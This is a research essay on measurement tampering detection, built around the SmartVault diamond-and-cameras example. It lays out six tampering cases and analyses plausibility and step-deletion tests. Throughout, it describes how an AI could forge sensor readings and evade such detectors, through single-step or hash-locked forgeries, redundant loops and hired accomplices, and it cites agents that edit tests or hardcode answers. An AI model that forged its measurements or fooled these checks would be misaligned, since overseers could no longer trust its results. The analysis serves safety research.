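# Telling genuine outcomes from successful tampering when someone other than the AI attacks the sensors

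## An AI judged by its sensors, and six ways the readings can arise

People who oversee an AI often cannot see directly whether it did its job, so they rely on measurements such as a camera image, a test result or an account balance. An AI can get good measurements by doing the job, or sometimes by interfering with whatever produces them. Measurement tampering detection is the AI safety research problem of telling which of the two happened when the readings are the same.

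A thief who wants a diamond also wants the security cameras to keep showing it, so an AI guarding the diamond has to defend the cameras too. Footage of an undisturbed diamond may mean that the AI protected it or that the thief took it and faked the footage. Much of this work treats the AI as the only party with a reason to forge anything, which is a poor assumption when the AI's job is to guard something.

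### The diamond, the cameras and the robber

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the field its standard example. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond, along with a large array of sensors and actuators (the moving parts that a control system can operate). The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI operates them.

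The AI chooses its actions using a predictor, a model that developers have trained to forecast sensor measurements. The predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate some of these forecasts as good or bad, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many candidate sequences, and the AI carries out one whose forecast footage the second model rates highly.

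A person can follow some sequences from beginning to end, but many are far too complicated, and the owner can judge those only by the forecast footage. One such sequence might trap the robber. Another might swap the diamond for a replica or feed the camera a false picture, and its forecast footage would look just as good.

A 2022 follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, includes a version small enough to simulate. A robot can push rocks and a diamond around a grid. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate under the diamond reports weight. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can use those 200 steps to trap the robber, or to put diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate so that nobody notices the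 theft.

### How a reward for readings becomes a reward for forgery

A plan produces sensor readings *r*, and *y* is whether the diamond is really there. The owner cares about *y*, but the score depends only on *r*. Two plans with the same *r* therefore get the same score whatever they do to *y*, and an honest plan can score no higher than a successful forgery.

In practice, the honest plan may well lose. Suppose the best honest plan holds off nine robbers in ten, while a plan that loops old footage produces a good picture 99 times in a hundred. The search selects the looping plan. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile to the owner, as long as the looping plan is among the candidates and the predictor is good enough to forecast that it works. Both conditions become more likely as systems improve.

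Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, leads to the same result more gradually. Training makes whatever the AI did before a high reward more likely next time, so if a forged reading goes undetected once, the AI becomes more likely to forge again. This is a form of specification gaming, which is common. DeepMind (2020) collected around 60 examples of AI systems that exploited loopholes in their task, and compared the behaviour to that of a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. The problem has since become a concern in testing finished models too. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that their scoring functions must resist gaming or subversion by the models they score.

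### What the predictor represents and the camera leaves out

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but they do not want to rely on them. An owner who has to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an arms race with it. They want a method that would work even if the AI could defeat every sensor in the building.

Their alternative begins with the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the picture will stay perfect after a robber has stolen the diamond. Some part of its computation must then track the tampering, because it would otherwise have no basis for a correct forecast once the camera stops showing the room. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report it.

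The obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The training questions have to come from easy situations, because people can answer reliably only when they understand what happened. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in hard situations.

But two different reporters would pass that training. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a list of what occupies each point in space. One reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds the diamond in the list and translates its position into the owner's terms, such as "inside the vault," "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country." The other, their "human simulator," ignores the list and works out what a person watching the forecast footage would conclude, so it answers that the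 diamond is safe when the video is well forged. In easy situations both give the same answers, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If the people who wrote the answers made a few mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues tried several richer kinds of training data and found a counterexample to each. One idea was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label the result truthfully. This defeats a reporter that imitates the watchers, but not one that imitates the best reasoning any person could do from the same footage. The second reporter would still miss tampering by an AI that exploits physics no person understands. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

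Footage of a safe diamond has an expected history, in which the diamond stayed put and working sensors recorded it. The owner only needs to know whether that history or some other one produced the footage. Christiano and colleagues list some of the others, using people on camera instead of a diamond. The data may not come from the camera at all, or a working camera may be pointed at a moving picture. The figures in front of the camera may be automata built to look human, or real people acting happy. Any of these can look normal, but only because "someone somewhere did additional work".

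The diamond example leaves open who tampers with the camera. In one passage it is the AI, and in another it is the robber. This makes no difference to the question being studied, whether the diamond is there.

### What counts as measurement tampering

Whether the AI or someone else attacked the sensors matters to a narrower problem within eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, set out in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). The paper defines measurement tampering as an AI doing something bad and purposefully tampering with several measurements at once to make it look as if it had done something good. The measurements must also be robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance, so that a joint failure requires some "intention".

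The quotation marks around "intention" are in the original, and the word makes a weaker psychological claim than it usually does. Its use rests on the argument that several false good readings are unlikely to coincide by chance. If three sensors each give a false good reading one time in a hundred, independently of one another, all three will do so together one time in a million. An owner who finds three false good readings at once therefore has strong grounds to think that somebody arranged them, provided the sensors are independent (three cameras that share a cable are not). But the argument doesn't show that the AI was responsible, although the definition names the AI.

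The measurements can all come from one device. Roger and colleagues count a single video as enough, because it has many parts that can be inconsistent with one another. They also dropped the older phrase "sensor tampering" after Christiano suggested that "sensor" gives people too narrow a picture of the problem.

One could fairly object that the category is poorly defined. Roger and colleagues place it within reward hacking, where an AI does something bad and still receives a high reward. They divide reward hacking into specification gaming, where the behaviour is good according to the reward as the developers wrote it down, and reward tampering, where the behaviour is bad according to the written reward but a high number still reaches the training algorithm. An AI that forges the vault's footage has gamed the specification if the developers promised a point for the appearance of a diamond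 in the vault, and has tampered with the reward if they promised a point for an actual diamond there. Roger and colleagues accept both descriptions. A critic can reply that if forging measurements may be ordinary specification gaming, they need to explain what distinguishes it from other specification gaming, and in what sense the measurements were robust to begin with.

The dependence on wording seems harmless, since what the AI did to the cameras is the same either way. The demand to say what "robust" means is a more serious objection. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a coding agent can cheat on programming problems in at least two ways: it can edit the files that hold the tests, or it can write the expected answers straight into its program. Editing the files is tampering by any definition. An agent that writes in the answers leaves the tests alone, and they correctly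 show that the program returned the right outputs. Whether that counts as forging a robust measurement or exploiting a flimsy one depends on how hard the tests were to fool. That is a matter of degree, so the term has borderline cases, but a vault whose cameras no longer register the room is clearly not one of them.

Once other people enter the vault, the term "measurement tampering" needs a wider meaning. From here on, it means interfering with several measurements, no matter who does it, so that they show a good outcome whether or not it occurred. An outsider is any person or AI, other than the AI being judged, that acts on the outcome or the measurements.

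### Examples that overseers can trust, and examples they cannot

Roger and colleagues think that detecting tampering may be easier than eliciting latent knowledge in general, because whoever tampers has to get several measurements right and may make a mistake. The plausibility test uses this idea by flagging a plan if a worse-executed version of it could have left inconsistent measurements. Like the other methods in this family, it needs examples to learn from, which come in two sets.

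The trusted set contains cases simple enough for overseers to know that nobody tampered with any measurement, so they can treat the readings as true. The untrusted set covers a wider and harder range of cases, in which some tampering occurs and overseers do not know where. It also has readings, but overseers cannot look up the truth for a sample of it because they do not understand the situations it contains. Ordinary training can produce this division. Developers might first train an AI to imitate human demonstrations and still be able to follow what it does. They might later let it optimise for reward, and its behaviour may then become hard to decipher.

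Christiano and colleagues allowed some clumsy, obvious tampering into their easy examples, while Roger and colleagues keep it out of the trusted set. An overseer would need an extra measurement, held in reserve, to label a complete forgery as such, and Roger and colleagues want methods that work even when the AI can fool that measurement too.

A trusted set of examples is harder to obtain when outsiders could also tamper with the cameras. Overseers who understand every step of the AI's plan can rule out tampering by the AI, but not by a robber. They need separate assurance that no robber interfered, for instance because they collected the examples at a closed test site.

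When all measurements are positive, the case is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. Roger and colleagues avoided "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe a classifier's outputs, while theirs describe the state of the world before any classifier is applied.

### Six cases

An outsider who may go after the diamond, the cameras or both gives the vault six cases worth separating.

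| Who attempts tampering | Does the tampering succeed? | Is the diamond there? | What the cameras show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: nobody | No attempt | Yes | The diamond |
| Case B: the AI | Yes | No | The diamond |
| Case C: an outsider | No, the AI blocks it | Yes | The diamond |
| Case D: an outsider | Yes | No | The diamond |
| Case E: the AI or an outsider | Yes | Yes | The diamond |
| Case F: an outsider | Yes | Yes | An empty pedestal |

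In Case A, no robber comes. Case B may well involve a robber, who changes the outcome by stealing the diamond while the AI changes the measurements by looping old footage to hide the loss. In Case C, the robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras, and the AI prevents both. In Case D, he succeeds at both. This case includes an AI that tried hard to stop him and failed as well as one that didn't intervene, and you couldn't tell which from the footage or the empty pedestal.

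Case E is plausible because a careful robber would loop the footage before going for the diamond. If the AI catches him in between, the cameras show a diamond because of the loop, but the diamond is still there. An AI could also bring about this case by looping the footage as insurance and then guarding the diamond successfully.

In case F, somebody who would benefit from the AI's failure makes an intact vault look robbed. This is tampering only in a looser sense, since the forged readings show a bad outcome rather than a good one, but it is not far-fetched. Roger and colleagues included a version of it in one of their datasets, where another party tries to make it seem that an AI missed its profit target.

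A robber who tries to steal the diamond without tampering with the cameras doesn't need a separate row, because the footage is accurate whether or not he succeeds.

Cases A to E can give identical readings, so the owner cannot tell them apart from the footage alone. The owner needs other evidence, such as the AI's plan, the computation inside the predictor, or a check the forger did not anticipate. Case F looks different from the other five, and the owner could easily mistake it for an ordinary robbery.

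Cases A, C and E are real positives, and Cases B and D are fake positives. Case F is neither, because its readings are negative. Roger and colleagues at one point describe real positives as cases without tampering and fake positives as cases with it. That shorthand is accurate if only Cases A and B occur, but it is wrong for Case E, a real positive with tampering, and awkward for Case C, where someone tried to tamper and failed.

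Roger and colleagues acknowledge that other actors could attack the measurements, but judge this irrelevant in most scenarios. They are surely right about an AI that solves programming exercises on an isolated machine. Their example of an AI that runs a power plant is less clear. They worry that such an AI might hack the electricity meters instead of generating electricity, but a fraudster might hack the same meters. The operator then faces Case C or Case D, depending on whether the AI kept the fraudster out. In the vault example, the AI is needed only because of outsiders.

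### Is it genuine, and whose doing was it?

An owner looking at good footage has two easily confused questions to answer. The first is whether the outcome is genuine, which decides the reward. The AI should get the reward if it kept the diamond safe, as in Cases A, C, E and F, but not if it lost the diamond, as in Cases B and D. The second is whose doing it was, which decides how to respond to the AI.

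Cases B and D show why the owner needs to know more than whether the diamond is still there. In both cases the diamond is gone and the footage hides the loss, so the AI should not be rewarded. In Case B the AI deceives its owner, who should take it out of service or retrain it. In Case D the AI may be honest but outmatched by the thief, and the sensible response could be stronger locks. An owner who mistakes Case B for Case D would buy new locks and keep a deceptive AI. With the reverse mistake, the owner might discard an honest AI and would fail to examine how the thief got in.

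Mistaking Case C for a fake positive does a different kind of damage. In Case C, the AI defended both the diamond and the cameras, which is about as well as it can perform. If a detector notices signs of attempted tampering and the owner withholds the reward, training discourages the AI from defending the cameras, and the next robber can take them over more easily.

In Case E the diamond is safe, so on the outcome alone the AI has earned its reward. If the AI looped the footage, the owner should still be alarmed, because the same trick would have hidden a theft. The dataset that Roger and colleagues modelled on the vault included some similar examples, in which the diamond was present and every reading was positive, but at least one reading would have been positive without the diamond. They left those examples out when they tested their detectors, reasoning that a detector of diamonds and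 a detector of tampering can each remove the incentive to tamper. That is reasonable if the only concern is how to reward the AI, since an AI whose reward depends on the diamond being there gains nothing from looping the footage. But it doesn't help the owner decide whether to keep an AI that did so.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. If the owner learns that the diamond is gone even though the footage looks perfect, the case could still be B or D. If the owner learns that a robber attacked the cameras, and the screen still shows a diamond, it could be C, D or E.

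## Judging a plan by how its failure would look

A botched forgery usually leaves evidence in the footage, though a perfect one leaves none. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond. If an AI hacks one camera and fails to hack the other, the first shows a diamond and the second shows an empty pedestal. If it hacks both but the footage looks fake, the owner also knows that something went wrong. When an honest plan fails, the cameras still agree. For example, if the AI tries to lock the vault but does it badly, a thief takes the diamond and both cameras show an empty pedestal.

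Roger and colleagues base the plausibility test on this contrast. They hope that any forgery, if poorly executed, would be reasonably likely to leave evidence, while poor execution of an honest plan only makes a consistently bad result more likely. This assumes that only the AI interferes with the cameras, which is no longer true once a robber attacks them too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined an earlier form of the idea in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2021). Several researchers had suggested recognising hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering. A forger has to specify what the camera should show. A plan with almost all the same actions but a slightly different specification might make the camera show a physically impossible scene. A person who saw that scene could reject the original plan without understanding how the forgery worked.

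### Removing steps from the plan

One way to make "poorly executed" precise is to leave out some of the plan's steps. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (1 May 2025), by David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC until January 2025, describes a version of this. The owner deletes some of the AI's actions and uses the predictor to find what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only the rest. The owner repeats this with other deletions and flags the plan if any of them gives an incoherent picture. Matolcsi warns that the series probably misrepresents ARC's thinking in places, so this may not be exactly what others at ARC had in mind.

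Write *A* for the set of steps in the plan and *s* for the starting situation. Let *f*(*s*, *B*) be the readings that the predictor forecasts if the AI carries out only the steps in *B*, in their original order. Let *C*(*r*) be 1 if the readings *r* contradict one another and 0 if they do not. The rule is then:

Flag *A* if *C*(*f*(*s*, *B*)) = 1 for at least one *B* ⊆ *A*.

With two cameras, the test records 1 for a camera that shows the diamond and 0 for one that shows an empty pedestal. In Case B, a thief takes the diamond, and the AI loops old footage on the first camera and then on the second. In Case A, the AI locks the door and bars the window, but no thief comes, so the diamond is there whichever steps the owner deletes. The comparison is harder for the test if the same honest plan faces a thief who ignores the cameras and enters through whichever opening the AI has left unsecured.

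| Steps the AI carries out | Case A: honest plan, no thief | Honest plan, thief ignores the cameras | Case B: AI loops the footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Second only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The owner would normally see only the bottom row, where all three columns agree. Removing either step of the forgery makes the camera recordings conflict, so the test flags Case B. Removing a step from the honest plan leads at worst to a theft that both cameras record, so that plan passes the test.

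### What has to be true for this to work

The readings need enough detail to contradict one another. A single yes-or-no reading can't do that, since an honest plan could produce either answer. If *k* yes-or-no sensors report on the same fact, only two of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible patterns are consistent. With three sensors, six of the eight patterns are contradictory.

Contradictions also have to be rare when nobody tampers. That is a reasonable assumption for two cameras pointed at one diamond, but not for software tests, because a program with an ordinary bug may pass some tests and fail others. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, inconsistent results are not strong evidence of tampering in their dataset of programming problems.

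The forgery must consist of separable steps, so that an AI could complete only some of them. Looping two cameras one after the other meets this requirement.

The predictor has to represent failed attempts as well as successful ones. Nobody can rerun a night in the vault with half the AI's actions missing, so the owner relies on the predictor's forecast of what would have happened. A predictor could be very accurate about complete plans and still be poor at forecasting incomplete ones, because few plans in its training data would have had steps missing at random. ARC described a similar problem with asking a predictor about sensors that nobody had installed. If the predictor can work out which sensors exist, it may treat a description of an uninstalled one as a sign that something odd happened to the data, and forecast the oddity instead of what the sensor would have registered. A plan full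 of gaps could cause a similar mistake.

Finding the steps is also hard in practice. If the AI wrote its plan in English, the owner could cross out half the sentences. But a capable AI might use a code that no person can read, so nobody would know where one step ends and the next begins. Matolcsi expects that fairly crude deletions would still expose some forgeries, and is enthusiastic about related experiments that add noise to an AI's internal activity and look for signs of deception.

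### Which failures count as plausible?

Roger and colleagues put "plausible" in quotation marks and say they do not know whether the notion is "even fully coherent". They don't elaborate, but the trouble is that almost any plan could fail badly enough to produce contradictory footage. A robot on its way to lock the door could trip over a cable and disconnect one camera. If that counts as a plausible failure, the test flags every plan that sends a robot across the room. If only likely failures count, someone has to estimate how likely each failure is and decide on a threshold.

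A second problem is that "poor execution" depends on what the AI was trying to do. Turning a camera towards the wall might be a clumsy step in a forgery or in a repair. To tell which, the owner would need to know whether the AI was trying to tamper, which is what the test is meant to find out.

The version that deletes steps avoids this, because it counts every subset of the steps and ignores what the AI was trying to do. But it flags some honest plans. Suppose the AI turns the first camera aside to reach a lock behind it, then turns it back. If the owner deletes the last step, the first camera shows a wall while the second shows the diamond. The claim that half of an honest plan never gives an incoherent picture is therefore true of work on locks and window bars, but not of work on the sensors. An owner could forbid the AI to touch the cameras, but that only makes sense while nobody else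 threatens them.

### The number of subsets

A plan with *n* steps has 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets. In the grid world with the rocks and the pressure plate, the robot has 200 time steps before the robber wakes. If it acts at every step, its plan has about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> subsets, too many for any computer to check. Matolcsi raises this objection but is not very worried, since an efficient search could probably find the revealing subsets.

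For simple forgeries, that optimism seems right. Suppose forging each of the two cameras takes one step, and the owner tosses a coin to keep or drop each step in the plan. Half the time, exactly one forging step survives and the cameras disagree. Ten such trials would all miss the forgery only about once in a thousand. If forging each camera takes ten steps, all of them necessary, coin tosses leave exactly one forgery intact in only about one trial in 500. But deleting a single forging step would break one forgery and leave the other working, so the owner could find the contradiction in at most 200 trials by deleting one step at a time.

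Checking every subset might not be desirable. An honest plan with 20 steps has just over a million subsets. If the predictor wrongly forecasts a contradiction for one subset in a million, checking them all would turn up about one false contradiction on average. A usable test would therefore have to check relatively few subsets, so it could miss a forgery that only an unusual combination of deletions exposes.

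### Forgeries that do not come apart

Some forgeries have no subset of actions that would reveal the tampering if done alone. If both cameras feed one recorder, the AI might replace the recorder's output with a single command. Both cameras would appear to show the diamond with the command and the theft without it. Separate recorders would block this trick, but Roger and colleagues think that some kinds of tampering might never leave evidence when they fail, and they are unsure whether anyone can set up measurements to prevent that.

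An AI could also make a long forgery behave like a single step. ARC gives an extreme example that uses a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data change. The AI first installs a device that will cut power to the AI's motors unless the hash of its next 50,000 actions matches one chosen in advance. If action 34,279 is changed, the device disables the AI and no tampering happens. Without the device, that change should turn the hidden forgery into a visible one.

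Matolcsi's version can in principle deal with this device, because some subsets leave out both the device and one of the steps that forge a camera. But the owner may have to search about 1.25 billion pairs of deletions to find one, and if the AI installed ten such devices, the owner would have to search for eleven deletions at once. ARC also describes a less contrived possibility, in which there is no device to delete. In a chaotic environment, the action at step 17 may affect what the AI can do at step 140, so a forgery may work only if the AI has prepared for it from the beginning.

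These examples matter more because the owner wants to use the test to choose between plans, rather than take them at random. Discarding every plan the test flags leaves behind the forgeries it can't flag, so a kind of forgery that was rare among the candidates could become common among the plans the AI carries out.

Hiring somebody is a much more ordinary way to forge everything at once. The AI might pay a technician to loop both cameras, or build a second AI to do it. Its own plan is then to find the technician and send the money. The technician will loop both cameras unless the owner deletes either step, in which case there is no forgery. This is still Case B, because the technician works for the AI.

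ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives two replies to the objection that an AI could delegate the tampering. First, overseers can watch the AI's actions closely for signs that it is recruiting people or creating other agents. Second, ARC argues that it would be a mistake to give up on a method because of delegation before getting it to work when the AI tampers directly. Any agent the AI recruits or creates must still act deliberately to forge the readings, so a method that catches the AI's own tampering may also catch the agent's.

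Extending the plausibility test would mean deleting some of the technician's actions, which works only if the predictor represents those actions separately, and it may not. Matolcsi compares this to how people expect to find food in a shop because they know the staff are competent and that stocking the shelves is their job, even though they don't know where the shop buys its food or how it gets there. A predictor might likewise forecast good footage because a competent technician wants the money. That forecast contains no separate step for each camera, so the test can't delete some steps and keep others.

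In a 2026 comment on the series, a researcher who had returned to ARC agreed that if an AI builds another AI, the owner will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and added that ARC's approach offers no guarantee about such successors. Close supervision is therefore the more useful of the two replies for now, but it depends on overseers recognising delegation in plans they may not understand.

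### Deleting reasons instead of actions

ARC also discussed a version that might handle the technician. The owner would delete part of the explanation of why the AI's actions lead to good footage, rather than deleting the actions themselves. ARC uses "explanation" to mean a formal account of how the predictor's computation arrives at its forecast, which people probably couldn't read. One part of the explanation is that the technician will loop the first camera, and another is that the technician will loop the second. Removing one of these parts would give a contradiction, even though no single action by the AI corresponds to that part.

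Nobody has yet defined this kind of deletion well enough to use it. The explanation of an honest plan also depends on facts about the world, such as gravity staying constant. It is unclear what a predictor should forecast with that fact removed. If it should forecast footage that makes no sense, the test would flag every honest plan.

In its 2022 work on mechanistic anomaly detection, the Alignment Research Center sketched how part of a simple causal explanation could be deleted. Suppose a robber tampers with a camera and a pressure plate. A partial explanation might keep the links from the tampering to the good picture and to the good weight reading, but drop the link that explains why the two go together. The Center's purpose was to check whether readings came about for the normal reason, but the plausibility test would need a similar operation.

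The sketch depends heavily on which partial explanations count. The Alignment Research Center wants choosing one to work like picking terms from a sum. If the choice could be tailored to individual cases, every reading would have an acceptable partial explanation. The same freedom would damage the plausibility test in the opposite direction, because an owner who could cut an explanation anywhere might be able to derive a contradiction from any plan.

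ARC's research has changed since Matolcsi left, and ARC now says that the 2025 series omits much of what it considers central to its agenda. In 2025, its researchers expected to have to decide which facts about a model deserved an explanation. According to the 2026 comment, they now hope to learn one explanation of the whole model during training, with roughly as many parameters as the model. That explanation could supply the parts to delete, but someone would still have to identify which deletions correspond to a plan going badly.

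In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of what causes the readings. ARC has not spent much time on this recently because the main obstacle is finding the explanations in the first place. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To try the plausibility test today, an owner would have to delete actions.

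## Why a defended sensor looks like a forged one

Suppose a robber wants to steal the diamond and loop the footage from two cameras, and the AI plans to keep him away from the diamond and both cameras. If the owner deletes half of that plan, the robber in the forecast may take the diamond but reach only one camera. That camera shows a diamond, the other shows an empty pedestal, and the test flags the plan. But the robber did the tampering in the forecast, and the AI's complete plan would have prevented it.

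### The objection, premise by premise

Roger and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach, and Matolcsi raises it to ARC's. It rests on four premises:

1. An outsider goes after the outcome and also tries to forge several measurements.
2. If he forged only some of them, they would contradict one another.
3. How many he manages to forge depends on how well the AI defends them, so a badly executed defence could let him forge some and not others.
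4. The test flags a plan if a badly executed version of it could have left contradictory measurements.

The test therefore flags both an AI that successfully defended the diamond and the cameras (Case C) and one that forged the footage (Case B), so the owner can't tell from a flag which happened.

Roger and colleagues differ from Matolcsi on whose bad execution counts. They consider it plausible that the owner would see evidence of tampering whenever any actor tries to tamper. Case C then looks like successful tampering by anyone, including the robber in Case D. Matolcsi deletes only the AI's actions, and in his example, deleting half of them leaves half the cameras open to the robber.

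It is safe to assume that the outsider attacks several sensors. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, an early response to the original report on eliciting latent knowledge, contrasts a thief with an AI that plans for a good score. The thief wants to fool the people watching, so he has a reason to fool every sensor they might look at. The AI gains nothing by fooling a sensor that doesn't affect its score, and may well leave it alone.

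The other premises can fail. A cautious robber who finds that he can loop only one camera may go home without the diamond, and then the cameras still agree. The AI might also defend everything with one step, such as locking the only door to the building. The cameras agree whether the robber is locked out or gets in, takes the diamond and loops them both, so this plan passes the test. But anyone who picks that lock can reach both the diamond and the cameras. Guarding each of them separately is safer, yet an AI that does so fails the test.

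Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges the weakness and had no proposed solution. He calls it a somewhat serious shortcoming but worries more about others, above all that nobody knows how to implement the method. That ranking is sensible for a research group, but someone using a working version to protect a vault would probably rank this weakness higher.

ARC recommends Matolcsi's series to readers who want to understand objections to its agenda, but the replies to the series deal with other points. One ARC researcher, responding to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, did list false alarms among the objections that seemed most important. But the false alarms Matolcsi discusses at most length come from honest plans that look unfamiliar, whether or not anyone attacks a camera. The long comment from 2026 covers explanations and AIs that build other AIs, and doesn't mention tampering by outsiders. In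 a later overview, another ARC researcher describes the line of work on detecting abnormal reasons for good readings as "mostly on the back burner".

### Eight subsets, twice

Neither Roger and colleagues nor Matolcsi works through an example in full, but two cameras and three steps are enough for one.

In Case C, a robber tries to remove the diamond and forge cameras 1 and 2. The AI takes three steps, guarding the diamond and each camera, and each step stops one of the robber's attempts. In this version of Case B, there is no robber, and the AI itself removes the diamond and forges both cameras. All forgeries are perfect, so a forged camera shows exactly what a working one would show if the diamond were there. The owner deletes only the AI's steps.

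Each plan has eight subsets. As before, 1 stands for a camera that shows the diamond and 0 for an empty pedestal.

| Case C: what the AI still guards | Case B: what the AI still attacks | Diamond | Camera 1, camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, camera 1, camera 2 | Nothing | There | 1, 1 |
| Diamond, camera 1 | Camera 2 | There | 1, 1 |
| Diamond, camera 2 | Camera 1 | There | 1, 1 |
| Diamond | Camera 1, camera 2 | There | 1, 1 |
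| Camera 1, camera 2 | Diamond | Gone | 0, 0 |
| Camera 1 | Diamond, camera 2 | Gone | 0, 1 |
| Camera 2 | Diamond, camera 1 | Gone | 1, 0 |
| Nothing | Diamond, camera 1, camera 2 | Gone | 1, 1 |

The complete plan is in the top row for Case C and the bottom row for Case B. Each case gives five results where both cameras show the diamond, one where neither does, and two contradictions.

The results match because omitting a defence has the same effect as adding an attack. Let *t* be 1 if somebody takes the diamond and 0 if nobody does, and let *w* be 1 if somebody forges a particular camera and 0 if nobody does. That camera's reading is then

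1 − *t*(1 − *w*).

In Case B, the AI sets *t* or *w* to 1 by carrying out a step. In Case C, the robber sets it to 1 when the AI leaves out the matching guard. Each subset of one plan can therefore be paired with a subset of the other that gives the same readings. A rule based on whether any subset gives a contradiction, or on what share of them do, must give the same result for both plans.

Extra cameras of the same kind don't help. With *n* cameras, each plan has 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> subsets, of which 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 give contradictions. With ten cameras, that is 1,022 out of 2,048 for each plan.

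### Counting how many steps have to fail

The two complete plans differ in how many steps the owner must leave out to produce a contradiction. In Case B, leaving out one forging step is enough. In Case C, leaving out one camera's guard produces no contradiction, because the robber's forgery shows a diamond that is still there. The owner has to leave out the diamond's guard as well. A more careful test could therefore flag a plan only if leaving out a single step produces a contradiction.

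This also makes "plausible" more precise. Suppose each step fails independently one time in a hundred. The chance of a contradiction is then about 1 in 50 in Case B and 1 in 5,000 in Case C. An owner who set the threshold between those figures would flag the forger but not the defender.

The gap closes if forged footage differs visibly from live footage. Suppose the vault wall has a clock, and anyone who loops a camera uses footage from the same hour of the previous evening. If only the guard on camera 1 fails, the diamond is still safe, but the two cameras show different times. One failure is now enough to produce a contradiction in Case C too. Both plans give four contradictions in eight subsets and a 1.98 percent chance of a contradiction.

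So this repair depends on forgeries that nobody can spot while the diamond is in place. Owners would normally want to be able to spot them. A clock on the wall makes forgery harder, and the plausibility test relies on bad forgeries leaving evidence.

Counting failures also favors an AI that uses backups. An AI could loop each camera in two independent ways, so that deleting any single step wouldn't expose the forgery. The owner would then have to delete two steps, the same number as for the honest AI with perfect forgeries. With three ways of looping each camera, the forger would look safer than the defender. Conversely, if an honest AI uses one generator to power the guards on both the diamond and camera 1, deleting the step that starts the generator would produce a contradiction.

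### A theft that passes the test

Matolcsi's version flags some honest defenders, and it also misses some thefts. In Case D, the robber removes the diamond and forges both cameras. If the AI did nothing, its plan has no steps to delete, so the only subset is the empty one. Both cameras show a diamond, so the plan passes.

This can also happen when the AI was active. It could have spent the night polishing the floor, or it could have tried to guard everything and lost to a stronger robber at every point. In both cases its steps made no difference, so deleting them leaves the readings unchanged. An owner who deletes only the AI's steps will therefore flag an AI that stopped the robbery and pass one that ignored it.

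Case D is a failure if the owner uses the test to decide whether to believe the footage, and so whether to give a reward. If the owner uses the test to decide whether the AI is honest, it is fair to say that the test is only meant to catch tampering by the AI, and the AI didn't tamper in Case D.

### Deleting the robber's steps as well

One remedy is to let the owner delete the robber's steps too. In Case D, deleting the robber's forgery of camera 2 leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other showing none, so the test now detects the theft.

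It still flags Case C. The owner can delete the AI's guards on the diamond and camera 1 while leaving the robber's steps in place, which gives the same contradiction as before. Adding deletions to the list can't clear a plan, because every deletion that already exposed a contradiction is still on it.

Deleting the AI's steps and the robber's steps separately works better. The owner first removes the robber and deletes the AI's steps in every combination, then restores the AI's complete plan and deletes the robber's steps in every combination. Case C passes both rounds because the guards make no difference without a robber, and the robber's attempts fail when every guard is in place. The first round catches the AI that steals and forges, and the second catches the robber in Case D.

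This separates all three cases in the example, but it misses a theft by the robber that the AI covers up. Suppose the robber takes the diamond without touching the cameras, and the AI loops both cameras as soon as the diamond is gone. This is also Case B. If the owner removes the robber, nobody takes the diamond and the AI never loops the cameras. If the owner restores him, the AI loops both cameras whenever he succeeds. The cameras agree throughout both rounds.

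To expose the AI, the owner would have to delete one of its loops while the robber is still at work, but doing that also flags an honest defender. The AI can wait for a robber without arranging anything with one.

| What happened | Delete the AI's steps only | Delete both parties' steps in any mixture | Delete each party's steps in separate rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B: the AI steals and forges | Flags | Flags | Flags |
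| Case B: a robber steals, the AI hides it | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| Case C: the AI blocks everything | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| Case D: a robber succeeds, the AI is idle | Passes | Flags | Flags |

An owner would also have trouble finding the steps where the predictor works out what the robber does. The owner can edit the AI's plan, which is an input to the predictor, but the predictor has to infer the robber's plan, perhaps very roughly. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that if a thief can make the footage identical whether or not he succeeds, the predictor may not calculate whether he stole the diamond. There would then be no separate steps for the owner to delete. The post adds that a thief with access to the predictor could run it, see what it forecasts and do something else. It suggests assuming that thieves have no such access, which is reasonable for a jewel thief but less so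 for a hacker.

### One step that changes every camera

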